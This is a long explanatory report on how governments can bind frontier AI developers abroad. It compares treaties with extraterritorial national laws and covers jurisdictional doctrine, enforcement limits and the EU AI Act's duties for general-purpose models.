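# Regulating frontier AI developers across borders: binding international rules or national laws with extraterritorial reach

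## What are the two ways to bind an AI developer abroad?

A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in almost every country use these models. Governments elsewhere have two legal ways to impose rules on those companies. They can negotiate common rules with other states, and each state must then enforce those rules on the companies under its authority. Or they can pass their own laws and apply them to developers abroad.

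Suppose the Australian government wants independent experts to test a new model for its ability to break into computer systems before Australians can use it. The California company that trained the model has Australian customers and perhaps a sales office in Sydney, but its engineers, its records and the model itself are in another country, where Australian inspectors have no powers.

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was one of 22 political leaders who endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders wanted developers to accept mandatory testing before release and outside evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. They also asked members of the United Nations (UN) to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify that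 developers meet them. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22. The call creates no legal duties, so Australia would need a treaty or a statute to impose them.

### By treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments negotiate and sign a text, but a state usually isn't committed to the treaty's main duties until it ratifies the treaty, which means formally accepting those duties. Ratification often follows a vote in the state's parliament. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to ratify. A treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it.

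Even then, the company in California has no new duty. A treaty normally binds states, and it applies to a company only through each state's own law. If Australia, the United States and others agreed that every frontier model must pass an independent test, each government would owe the others a duty to require that test. American officials would still need authority under American law to make companies hand over their models, a regulator to check the results, and courts to punish refusal. A binding code consists of rules like this, which states agree in a treaty and then enforce on developers at home. The UN once tried and failed to negotiate a code of conduct for transnational corporations in general.

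A treaty also creates no duties for a state that doesn't join it. If Australia and a hundred other countries ratified a testing treaty but the United States did not, American law would stay the same. The members would have only their promises to each other about what to do in their own markets, which amounts to a set of coordinated national laws.

Governments often settle instead for soft law, which consists of written commitments by states or companies that no court or regulator can enforce. Examples include the September call and the accord that technology companies made at the White House in autumn 2026, in which they pledged internal monitoring of their models, outside auditors and independent board oversight. President Trump called the pledges "morally binding", according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Even soft law can take years. According to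 the same article, a UN group of experts on state conduct in cyberspace first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms.

### By statute

Australia's parliament could act alone and forbid any company to offer a model above a certain level of capability in Australia until an approved laboratory has tested it. This would be an extraterritorial law, one that applies to people or conduct outside the territory of the state that makes it. If the developer were in California, the sale would take place in Australia, but the testing, paperwork and any fixes to the model would take place in California. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that works this way.

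Australia's parliament could require an American AI developer to take a test without any other government's agreement, but enforcing that law would be harder. Australian officials could fine the developer's Sydney office, stop public bodies from buying the model, or order internet providers to block it. They could not search the company's headquarters without American cooperation. The developer would have to decide whether to take the test, leave the Australian market, or keep selling and risk the penalties.

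The developer's decision depends partly on how much the market is worth, which is why countries are interested in acting as a group. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, whose commentary PYMNTS summarised in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. Such countries, which have economic and diplomatic weight but rank well below the United States and China, are usually called "middle powers". *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on AI agents and international agreements, describes the same two options: the states at the frontier of AI development could strike new agreements, or middle powers could demand that AI agents meet certain standards before entering their markets.

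### Who the developers are, and where

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Many legislators have tried to regulate by model rather than by company. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this threshold was a poor proxy for capability. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. The paper also lists questions that a computing threshold leaves open, such as whether to count a training run that failed and had to restart. Jurisdictions could answer these differently, so the same model could be covered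 in one and not in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base regulation on a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing. They count five to ten firms in the United States that build frontier systems.

However, a spending threshold could miss a competitor that spends little. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost model alarmed investors in early 2025, had a twentieth of the staff of the American developer Anthropic at the end of that year, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. A threshold based on Californian budgets might exclude the foreign firms that the law most needed to cover.

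In late 2026, American companies hold the top places on an index that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, compiles from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in November with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google claimed 61 points for Gemini 4 Neon on a launch slide that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

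These positions change quickly. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Estimates of the American lead over China also vary with the measure. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence, using the LiveBench benchmark, found a gap of only 3%, with DeepSeek scoring 81.1 points and Anthropic 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

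Computing power is more lopsided. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio between the two countries higher, at roughly sixteen to one. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

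Other countries have smaller developers. France has Mistral, which The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* calls Europe's best model maker. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk on the Artificial Analysis index, adds South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In 2025 American organisations produced 50 notable models, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*.

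### Home states and market states

This geography divides governments into home states and market states. A developer's home state is the country where it has its headquarters and main operations. A market state is a country where people buy or use its models but where it is not based. The home state is the United States for Anthropic and OpenAI, and China for Moonshot and DeepSeek. Australia is a market state for all four. The two groups can overlap. Google is American, but Britain has some of a home state's powers over its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London.

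A home state can send inspectors to a developer's premises, demand internal documents and stop a training run. It can act on a model that the company uses only internally. It can also decide who abroad gets access to a model, as the American government showed in June 2026. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), which describes the episode, adds that officials appear to have pressed OpenAI into limiting its newest model as well. The government later lifted both sets of restrictions, but the fifteen partner countries had no legal means of preventing them.

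A market state's main power is to refuse entry, which works only when the developer wants to come in. Using that power also hurts the state itself. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, asks of a country that loses American models and data centres, "Are your factories going to still run?" Mensch was thinking of the United States cutting off access, and he has a competing product to sell, but a government that blocks a model for failing a safety test would face a milder form of the same problem. Most market states also cannot replace the models they block. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities on its own.

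The two groups also differ in what they want. American officials worry that rules at home would help China. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian rivals. Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough, because the fear of losing to China persists even though Chinese models keep testing months behind on benchmarks. Most market states have no such lead to protect and fewer domestic firms that would bear the cost of a rule.

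### The case for each

People who favour a treaty argue that if only the United States and China can inspect the leading developers before release, rules that bind those two governments matter more than rules made elsewhere. A treaty could also address the worry about rivals, since both sides would accept limits at the same time, provided each could check on the other. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and begins from expert warnings that advanced AI could lead to the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Keeping a model off its own market would do little to protect a country from harm on that scale. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat similar warnings from the industry's own leaders as grounds for urgent international legal work. A post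 on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog builds on a Chinese proposal of July 2025 and calls for a treaty-based body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

The main argument for national law is that a parliament can act quickly, without waiting for Washington or Beijing to agree. The country already has courts and regulators, and parliament can amend the law when the technology changes. The Indian Express article, which favors including China in a common system, concedes that a decade-long consensus process cannot keep pace with models whose abilities shift every few months. National law can also influence what happens abroad. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Economist that if America sets up its own system for regulating the release of powerful models, the rest of the world will sign up to it.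 Supporters of European regulation hope for a similar effect, since a developer that must meet a strict standard in one large market may find it simpler to meet that standard everywhere.

### Four tests

Four tests make it possible to compare the two approaches on the same terms.

**Coverage** means which developers a rule reaches. A testing rule that applied only to American companies would cover the top of the November ranking but miss Moonshot and DeepSeek. If Chinese models trail by six or seven months, models outside the rule would gain the abilities it was meant to control within about that time. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are even harder to cover. Many of the best ones are Chinese, and an Australian who has downloaded one no longer depends on a supplier that the government could block.

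**Stringency** is how much the rule demands. "Safety testing" might mean that a company runs its own checks and publishes a summary, or that outside experts get deep access to the model and can stop its release. Greater stringency can reduce coverage. Negotiators may win over a reluctant government by asking for less, and a market state that asks for more may drive some developers out of its market.

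The test of **compliance** is whether companies change their conduct because of the rule. Signed forms are weak evidence of this. A developer that already tests its models can obey a testing law without doing anything new, and the regulator would record full compliance even though the law had changed nothing. Better evidence would be that a company delayed a release, altered a model, or withdrew a product because of the rule.

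**Durability** is whether the rule survives political pressure, such as lobbying, a change of government or a threat of trade sanctions. A parliament can repeal its own statute, and most treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice, so neither form is guaranteed to last. The American restrictions of June 2026 were as strict as a rule on foreign access can be, and the government dropped them before the end of October. Durability has to be judged alongside stringency, since a rule that requires very little may last for decades simply because no company has a reason to fight it.

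## When may a state regulate a developer in another country?

International law gives a state much more freedom to make rules for people abroad than to enforce those rules there. Lawyers call the authority to make rules "prescriptive jurisdiction" and the authority to compel obedience "enforcement jurisdiction". Discussion of both usually starts with the 1927 Lotus judgment, which concerned a collision at sea.

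The French steamer Lotus struck a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, in international waters, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch during the collision, and prosecuted him for manslaughter. France argued that Turkey needed to point to a rule allowing it to try a foreigner for what he had done aboard a French ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, disagreed. It held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits this. On its own territory, though, a state may apply its laws to acts abroad unless international law forbids it. The court found no rule against the Turkish prosecution, and it noted that the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which it treated like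 Turkish soil.

The limit on enforcement has hardly changed since. An Australian inspector who entered a Texas data centre without American consent would break international law, even if Australia's parliament had authorised the visit. On rule-making, most lawyers now expect a state to have a "genuine connection" with whatever it regulates, which is more than the Lotus judges required. The phrase comes from the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, an influential American summary of the law from 2018. This test is loose. Hannah Buxbaum, a law professor who has compared practice in nearly twenty jurisdictions, told a January 2026 panel that international law does not significantly limit rule-making today, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritoriality in Flux* (2026).

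### Six grounds and one model

The Restatement recognises six kinds of connection. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) sets them out and then criticises some of them. Suppose, for example, that a Californian company trains a model in a Texas data centre. It sells access to a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the model over the internet.

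A state may regulate people, property and conduct on its territory. The United States may therefore regulate the training run, and Germany may regulate the sale because the customer buys and uses the service there. (Germany's rules on AI come largely from the EU, but the grounds are the same.) The territorial link can be very slight. *Jurisdiction Unbound* (Krisch, 2022) describes how American prosecutors charged football officials, most of them from Latin America and the Caribbean, over bribery schemes that developed mainly outside the United States. The prosecutors based jurisdiction on payments through American banks and trips through New York airports. No government seems to have protested.

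Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The United States could therefore still regulate the developer if it moved its training to Norway. Germany can't use nationality to regulate the developer, but it can forbid the Stuttgart manufacturer to use an untested model. Krisch finds that states have also stretched this ground, often treating any company active in their market, even if only online, as subject to their authority for its operations elsewhere.

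A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. If a fault in the model caused accidents in German factories, Germany could cite those effects to justify regulating the developer, even if the parties had signed the contract in California and all the computation took place in Texas.

The other three grounds are much less useful to a regulator of AI. The passive personality principle covers harm to a state's nationals abroad, such as a fraud that the model helped someone commit against a German tourist in Brazil. States use it mainly for terrorism and other serious crimes, so it would be a poor basis for a licensing scheme. The protective principle covers conduct directed against a state's security or other fundamental interests. It might cover knowingly helping hackers to attack the German government, but not selling software to a machine-tool maker. Universal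 jurisdiction requires no connection to the regulating state, but it applies only to crimes such as piracy, genocide and torture.

Both the United States and Germany may therefore regulate the sale, and neither has to defer to the other. American courts once weighed the interests of the states involved before applying American competition law abroad. The 1987 edition of the Restatement called this weighing "reasonableness" and treated it as a duty under international law, but the 2018 edition treats it as comity, meaning courtesy between states. Krisch concludes that almost no legal rules remain for deciding which state's claim comes first.

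### How effects became a ground

Competition lawyers developed the effects doctrine because a cartel can meet in one country and raise prices in another. In 1945 a federal appeals court in New York decided a case against Alcoa, the American aluminium producer. Several foreign producers, including a Canadian company with close ties to Alcoa, had used a Swiss company to set quotas for one another. Judge Learned Hand held that American competition law applied to agreements foreigners made abroad if the agreements were intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them.

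The Supreme Court went further in Hartford Fire Insurance v. California (1993). Nineteen American states and many private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, of conspiring with American firms to limit the cover available to American businesses. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed their conduct. The justices let the claims proceed by five votes to four, holding that American law applied to foreign conduct that was intended to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States. They found no true conflict with British law because it did not require anything that American law prohibited. On this reasoning, a Californian developer could avoid a German testing rule only by showing that American law forbade the test, not merely that California did not require it.

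The EU's Court of Justice accepted the doctrine in 2017. Intel, the American chipmaker, had paid the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to delay and then cancel laptops containing a rival's chips, and argued that the European Commission had no authority over deals about chips for delivery in China. The court ruled that the Commission could act if Intel's conduct would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Probable effects were enough, and the Commission could look at Intel's whole strategy instead of testing each deal separately. The court sent the case back for other reasons, but its test for jurisdiction stands.

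Judges have used similar reasoning for the internet. France's data protection authority wanted Google to remove certain links from every version of its search engine. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that existing EU law did not require this, but that the EU could pass legislation requiring it, because a link opened outside Europe can still harm a person in Europe. Meanwhile, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* explains, the court left member states free to order worldwide removal themselves. The same argument seems to cover a chatbot that gives users in Brazil false and damaging information about someone in Munich.

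### Market entry as a trigger

Governments often avoid arguing about effects by writing rules that are triggered by an event on their own territory, such as a sale or a ship's arrival in port. Officials then examine what the company did elsewhere to decide whether it has complied. The legal scholar Joanne Scott named this technique "territorial extension" in 2014.

Krisch gives several examples of EU rules that reach abroad. A foreign hedge fund that wants to offer its products in the EU must meet European standards on liquidity and risk management, unless its home state has equivalent ones. A ship that calls at an EU port must report its carbon emissions for the whole voyage, including the stretch outside European waters. The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign developers that enter the EU market. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, Scott wrote that EU law contains no presumption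 against extending its rules in this way, so European judges have no reason to start out reluctant. *The European Union experience of extraterritoriality* finds that the EU mostly justifies its own reach by reading the territorial principle broadly, but insists on the limits of international law when others regulate Europeans.

What triggers a rule can affect whether a state may apply it, even when the trigger has little to do with the conduct being regulated. Australia once required ships passing through the Torres Strait, between Australia and Papua New Guinea, to take a pilot. Singapore, the United States and others protested, and Australia had to limit the requirement to ships entering an Australian port. The reefs are just as dangerous to ships that sail past, but those ships have freedom of navigation and, unlike ships that enter port, have not accepted Australian authority.

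American "secondary sanctions" penalise companies in other countries for trading with states such as Cuba and Iran, even where the trade has no connection to the United States. The EU, China, India and Russia have objected, and Krisch reports that lawyers widely consider these sanctions unlawful where they go beyond denying access to the American market.

How well a state could defend an AI rule would depend on what triggers it. Germany could require any developer selling there to show that it had protected its model from theft during training in Texas. It would have a much weaker claim if it forbade any company in the world to train models without such protection. Krisch also finds that other states object less to light duties, such as reporting, than to criminal penalties, and object more when a foreign rule overrides an important policy of their own. A duty to report on the Texas training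 run would therefore attract less opposition than a German order to stop it, particularly if the US government had decided that the run should go ahead.

### The same model, unreleased

Now suppose the company finishes training and keeps the model for its own engineers. The United States keeps all its grounds for regulating, since the company and its computers are still there. Germany loses most of its grounds because the model is not sold or offered to users there. It has a territorial link only if, for example, the company has engineers in Munich who use the model or stores a copy on a server in Frankfurt.

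Germany could base jurisdiction on effects, arguing that a thief might steal the model or that the model might attack computers outside the company. The Intel judgment accepts probable effects but requires them to be immediate and substantial. It would be hard to meet that test with a small chance of a catastrophe at some unknown date. Germany could easily show effects if the model broke into a German hospital's network, but by then a rule meant to prevent the attack would have failed.

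The protective principle traditionally covers conduct aimed at a state, such as espionage, and a developer in California that trains a model for its own research isn't aiming at Germany. The argument for applying the principle anyway is that a model that could disable a power grid threatens national security wherever it runs. *Extraterritoriality, Climate Change, and National Security* (Ireland-Piper, 2026) defends extraterritorial laws on climate change, where the same kind of argument arises. But if dangerous capability alone were enough, nearly every government could claim authority over nearly every frontier developer and many weapons laboratories.

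Germany would do better to apply the rule to the company instead of the model, as banking law already does. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, requires foreign banks with subsidiaries in the United States to show that their worldwide operations have enough capital. Krisch finds that other governments do not seriously question this approach in principle. By analogy, Germany could require any developer that sells any model there to disclose safety tests of all its most capable models, including those it keeps for internal use. The argument is untested for AI, and it would fail against a developer that sold nothing in Germany, as might be true of a secretive laboratory or a military contractor.

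### Limits inside American law

American courts also presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. This presumption against extraterritoriality is a rule for interpreting American statutes, so it doesn't limit what Congress may do or protect an American company from German law.

The Supreme Court revived the presumption that federal statutes do not apply abroad in Morrison v. National Australia Bank (2010). Australian investors had bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange, and they sued in New York because part of the alleged fraud took place in Florida. The justices held that the securities fraud statute covered only purchases made on American exchanges or elsewhere in the United States. In Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum (2013), Nigerian plaintiffs accused Shell's parent companies of helping Nigerian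 forces commit abuses in Nigeria. The court threw out the case because the claims did not "touch and concern" the United States strongly enough.

RJR Nabisco v. European Community (2016) set out a two-step test for whether a US federal statute applies to conduct abroad. Judges first ask whether the statute clearly indicates that it applies abroad. If it does, they apply it abroad, within the limits Congress set. If it does not, they identify the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects, and apply the statute only if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

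If Congress required tests for "frontier models" without mentioning foreign developers, the law would probably cover a Chinese model sold in Ohio, because the sale takes place there, but not the training of a model in Hangzhou for Chinese customers. Congress could extend the law to that training with one clear sentence, and the consequences might be large. At the January panel, Maggie Gardner, another law professor, warned that lower courts increasingly apply statutes that expressly reach abroad as broadly as their wording permits. Her example was Hytera, a Chinese company that used Motorola's stolen radio designs. Because Hytera had shown its radios at American trade fairs, the courts let Motorola recover damages for sales around the world. The total award was over $540 million.

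American states face a different question about how far one state may control business in the others. National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023) concerned a Californian law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that the Constitution forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control business outside the state. The Supreme Court rejected so broad a rule and stressed that California treated its own farmers the same way.

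New York may therefore have considerable room to set conditions for models sold there, even if the developer has to meet them in California or Texas. The judgment offers less support to a state that tries to control a transaction with no link to its own market. Congress can also override state laws on interstate commerce. Most states have no presumption of their own against extraterritoriality, according to a fifty-state survey by the law professor Bill Dodge, reported on Transnational Litigation Blog. Many instead use choice-of-law rules to decide whose law should prevail.

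### Why fines stop at the border

Suppose a German regulator fines the Californian company €50 million, and the company has no money or property in Europe. The regulator could ask a Californian court to collect the fine, but the request would almost certainly fail. California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties, as do similar statutes in many other American states.

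Chief Justice John Marshall stated this principle in 1825, when he wrote that no country's courts carry out the penal laws of another. A fine is an act of government, so a court that collects one for a foreign state helps that state govern. Judges would also have to choose which foreign policies deserved their help. A German court might willingly collect a Canadian pollution fine but would not want to collect a fine that China had imposed on a newspaper, and explaining the difference would draw the judges into diplomacy.

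American courts treat compensation differently from fines. In 1892 the US Supreme Court distinguished laws that punish a public wrong from laws that give a remedy to a private person, and American courts enforce many foreign judgments that give private remedies. A state where a California developer does business could therefore give injured citizens a right to damages, which might be easier to collect in California than a regulator's fine. Governments can also agree to collect fines for each other. EU members agreed to do this in 2005, but the United States has no general arrangement with them for regulatory fines.

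A home state can go beyond refusing to help by passing a blocking statute, which forbids companies to obey a particular foreign law and may also bar courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on that law. The EU's 1996 statute prohibits European companies from complying with listed American sanctions and lets them sue for losses the sanctions cause. The US Congress passed one in 2012 against the EU's charge on airline emissions, and China adopted its own blocking rules in 2021.

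If Congress forbade American developers to give test results to foreign regulators, the Californian company would face the direct conflict that was missing in Hartford Fire. German law would still apply in Germany, so the company would have to break one of the two laws or stop selling there.

### Rules without a vote

If Germany sets conditions on AI training in Texas, they affect engineers and investors who cannot vote in Germany. Criddle argues that such laws can violate the right of peoples to self-determination, which entitles each people to choose the laws that govern it on its own territory. He links the practice to colonial rule and includes the EU's regulation of AI among his examples. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, reject the idea that companies consent to European rules by following them. They argue that Meta changed its data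 practices because disobeying was expensive, and that fear of a penalty does not make a rule legitimate.

The main reply is that people also lose control over their lives when they cannot regulate harm from abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritoriality and Self-Determination* points out that when a foreign cartel raises prices or foreign hackers disrupt an election, the victims have a claim to self-government too. It adds that customary international law depends largely on what states do, and that states have long regulated conduct abroad because of its effects at home. On this view, Criddle is describing the law he would like. The post seems right about current law, and Criddle himself concedes that few international lawyers share his starting point, but this doesn't settle whether current law is fair.

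Krisch's criticism is harder to answer, because it holds under the law as it stands. Almost any state can now claim authority over a multinational company, but only a few have markets large enough to make the claim effective. In practice the United States and the EU set rules for everyone else. Yet Krisch also sees that weaker states might welcome this, since a government that cannot control a multinational by itself may prefer a foreign regulator to none. South Africa, for example, told an American court in 2003 that foreign judges should not decide claims over apartheid, but later dropped the objection.

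AI developers have the weakest grounds for complaining that they cannot vote for the foreign governments that regulate them, because they can lobby in Brussels or leave the market. A Kenyan business that uses an American model can do neither, and it must accept whatever changes the developer makes for American or European regulators. It has no vote in Washington either, so leaving regulation to the developer's home state would not give it a say.

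Criddle would allow an extraterritorial law that enforces standards the people of the other country have already accepted, for instance in a treaty. Roger O'Keefe points out in his reply to Krisch, *Cooperative national regulation to secure transnational public goods* (2022), that many treaties, such as those against the financing of terrorism, already oblige their members to extend their laws in this way. Krisch doubts that common standards are enough, because the state that enforces them also decides what they mean. If a treaty required "adequate" testing of frontier models, a German regulator and a Californian developer could still disagree about whether a particular test was enough, and the regulator's reading would prevail in the German market unless a court overruled it. Krisch would prefer joint institutions in which the affected countries share such decisions, but he thinks they are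 unlikely to succeed in the current political climate.

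## Which laws already reach foreign AI developers?

The EU has the most extensive binding rules for companies that develop AI models, wherever those companies are based. South Korea, China and two American states have laws that apply to some of the same companies, while most other governments have no binding rules for model developers. These laws generally apply once a developer enters the local market, although South Korea's covers any conduct abroad that affects Korean users. The United States and China also use export controls to control who abroad may obtain their developers' technology.

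### The EU AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. (A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products.) Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists API access, downloads, cloud services and apps as ways of doing so. A Californian developer therefore comes under the Act when it first sells API access to a customer in Stuttgart, even if it has no office in Europe.

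The Commission also applies the Act to some models that a company never releases. It treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. This reading comes from non-binding guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether it is right. The Act itself excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

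Article 2 also covers foreign companies when people use the output of their AI systems in the EU. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. This clause does not mention models, so an American developer does not take on the duties of a model provider just because someone in Germany reads an email written with its model.

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act imposes heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can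 argue that the model lacks these capabilities, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and it may need this power for Chinese models. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training V3 took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. That is about a third of the EU threshold, although V3 was the basis for the model that had alarmed investors.

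Under the European Commission's current text of Article 53, every provider has four duties. It must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the regulator on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

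The copyright duty reaches furthest of the four. According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but do not bind anyone, the duty applies wherever the training took place. A developer that trains in Texas would have to respect a French newspaper's refusal to let AI companies copy its articles, even if American law allowed the copying.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture do not have to prepare either kind of documentation, unless the model has systemic risk.

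For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including those that arise during development. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among these risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and misuse, even if those computers are outside the EU.

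Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that even the EU does not require outside testers, so the developer may do all the testing itself. European law therefore falls short of the September 2026 call, endorsed by 22 leaders, which asked for outside evaluators.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's requests and must resign if it believes the developer is breaking the rules. This gives regulators a contact in the EU, but they cannot collect the developer's fine from the representative because the Act's fines for model providers apply only to the developer.

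### Investigations and fines under the Act

Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on models, which it does through its AI Office. The 27 national authorities therefore do not have to agree on how to treat a foreign developer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's three main powers as a sequence of increasing severity.

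The European Commission can first demand documents and information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has adopted procedural rules for these evaluations. A draft would have let its staff inspect the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

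Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a fine. The Commission may negotiate with the developer before making a request. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

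Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover below €500 million could therefore face a fine well above 3%. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the developer and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

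Some accounts give figures that differ from the 3% cap in Article 101 of the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act rules for GPAI models take effect on August 2* (Çelebi, 2025) gives a maximum of 7% or €35 million, but those figures are for companies that engage in AI practices the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of manipulation. Christoph describes a lower cap of 1% for developers that withhold information or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 applies the 3% cap to those breaches too.

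The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), an EU law that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, did not change these dates. The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm WSGR.

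### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Experts drafted it in consultation with companies and others, and the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has refused. Meta still has the same legal duties, so signing mostly affects how a company proves that it meets them.

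A signatory can point to the code's measures, while a company that has not signed must explain its own methods and persuade the Commission that they are adequate. Christoph reports that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to ask the others for more information. For the first year, which ended in August 2026, the Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission must consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which will probably help a company that has largely kept them.

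Signing the code also makes some of the Act's vaguer duties more specific. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Signatories must also write down in advance which risks they consider unacceptable, and not go ahead with a model that exceeds those limits.

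Following the code in full does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. Schwab and colleagues explain that only official European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and that none exist yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity and so extend it to companies that had not signed. Meta can therefore keep its own methods as long as the Commission finds them adequate.

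### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It codifies the effects doctrine by applying to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users.

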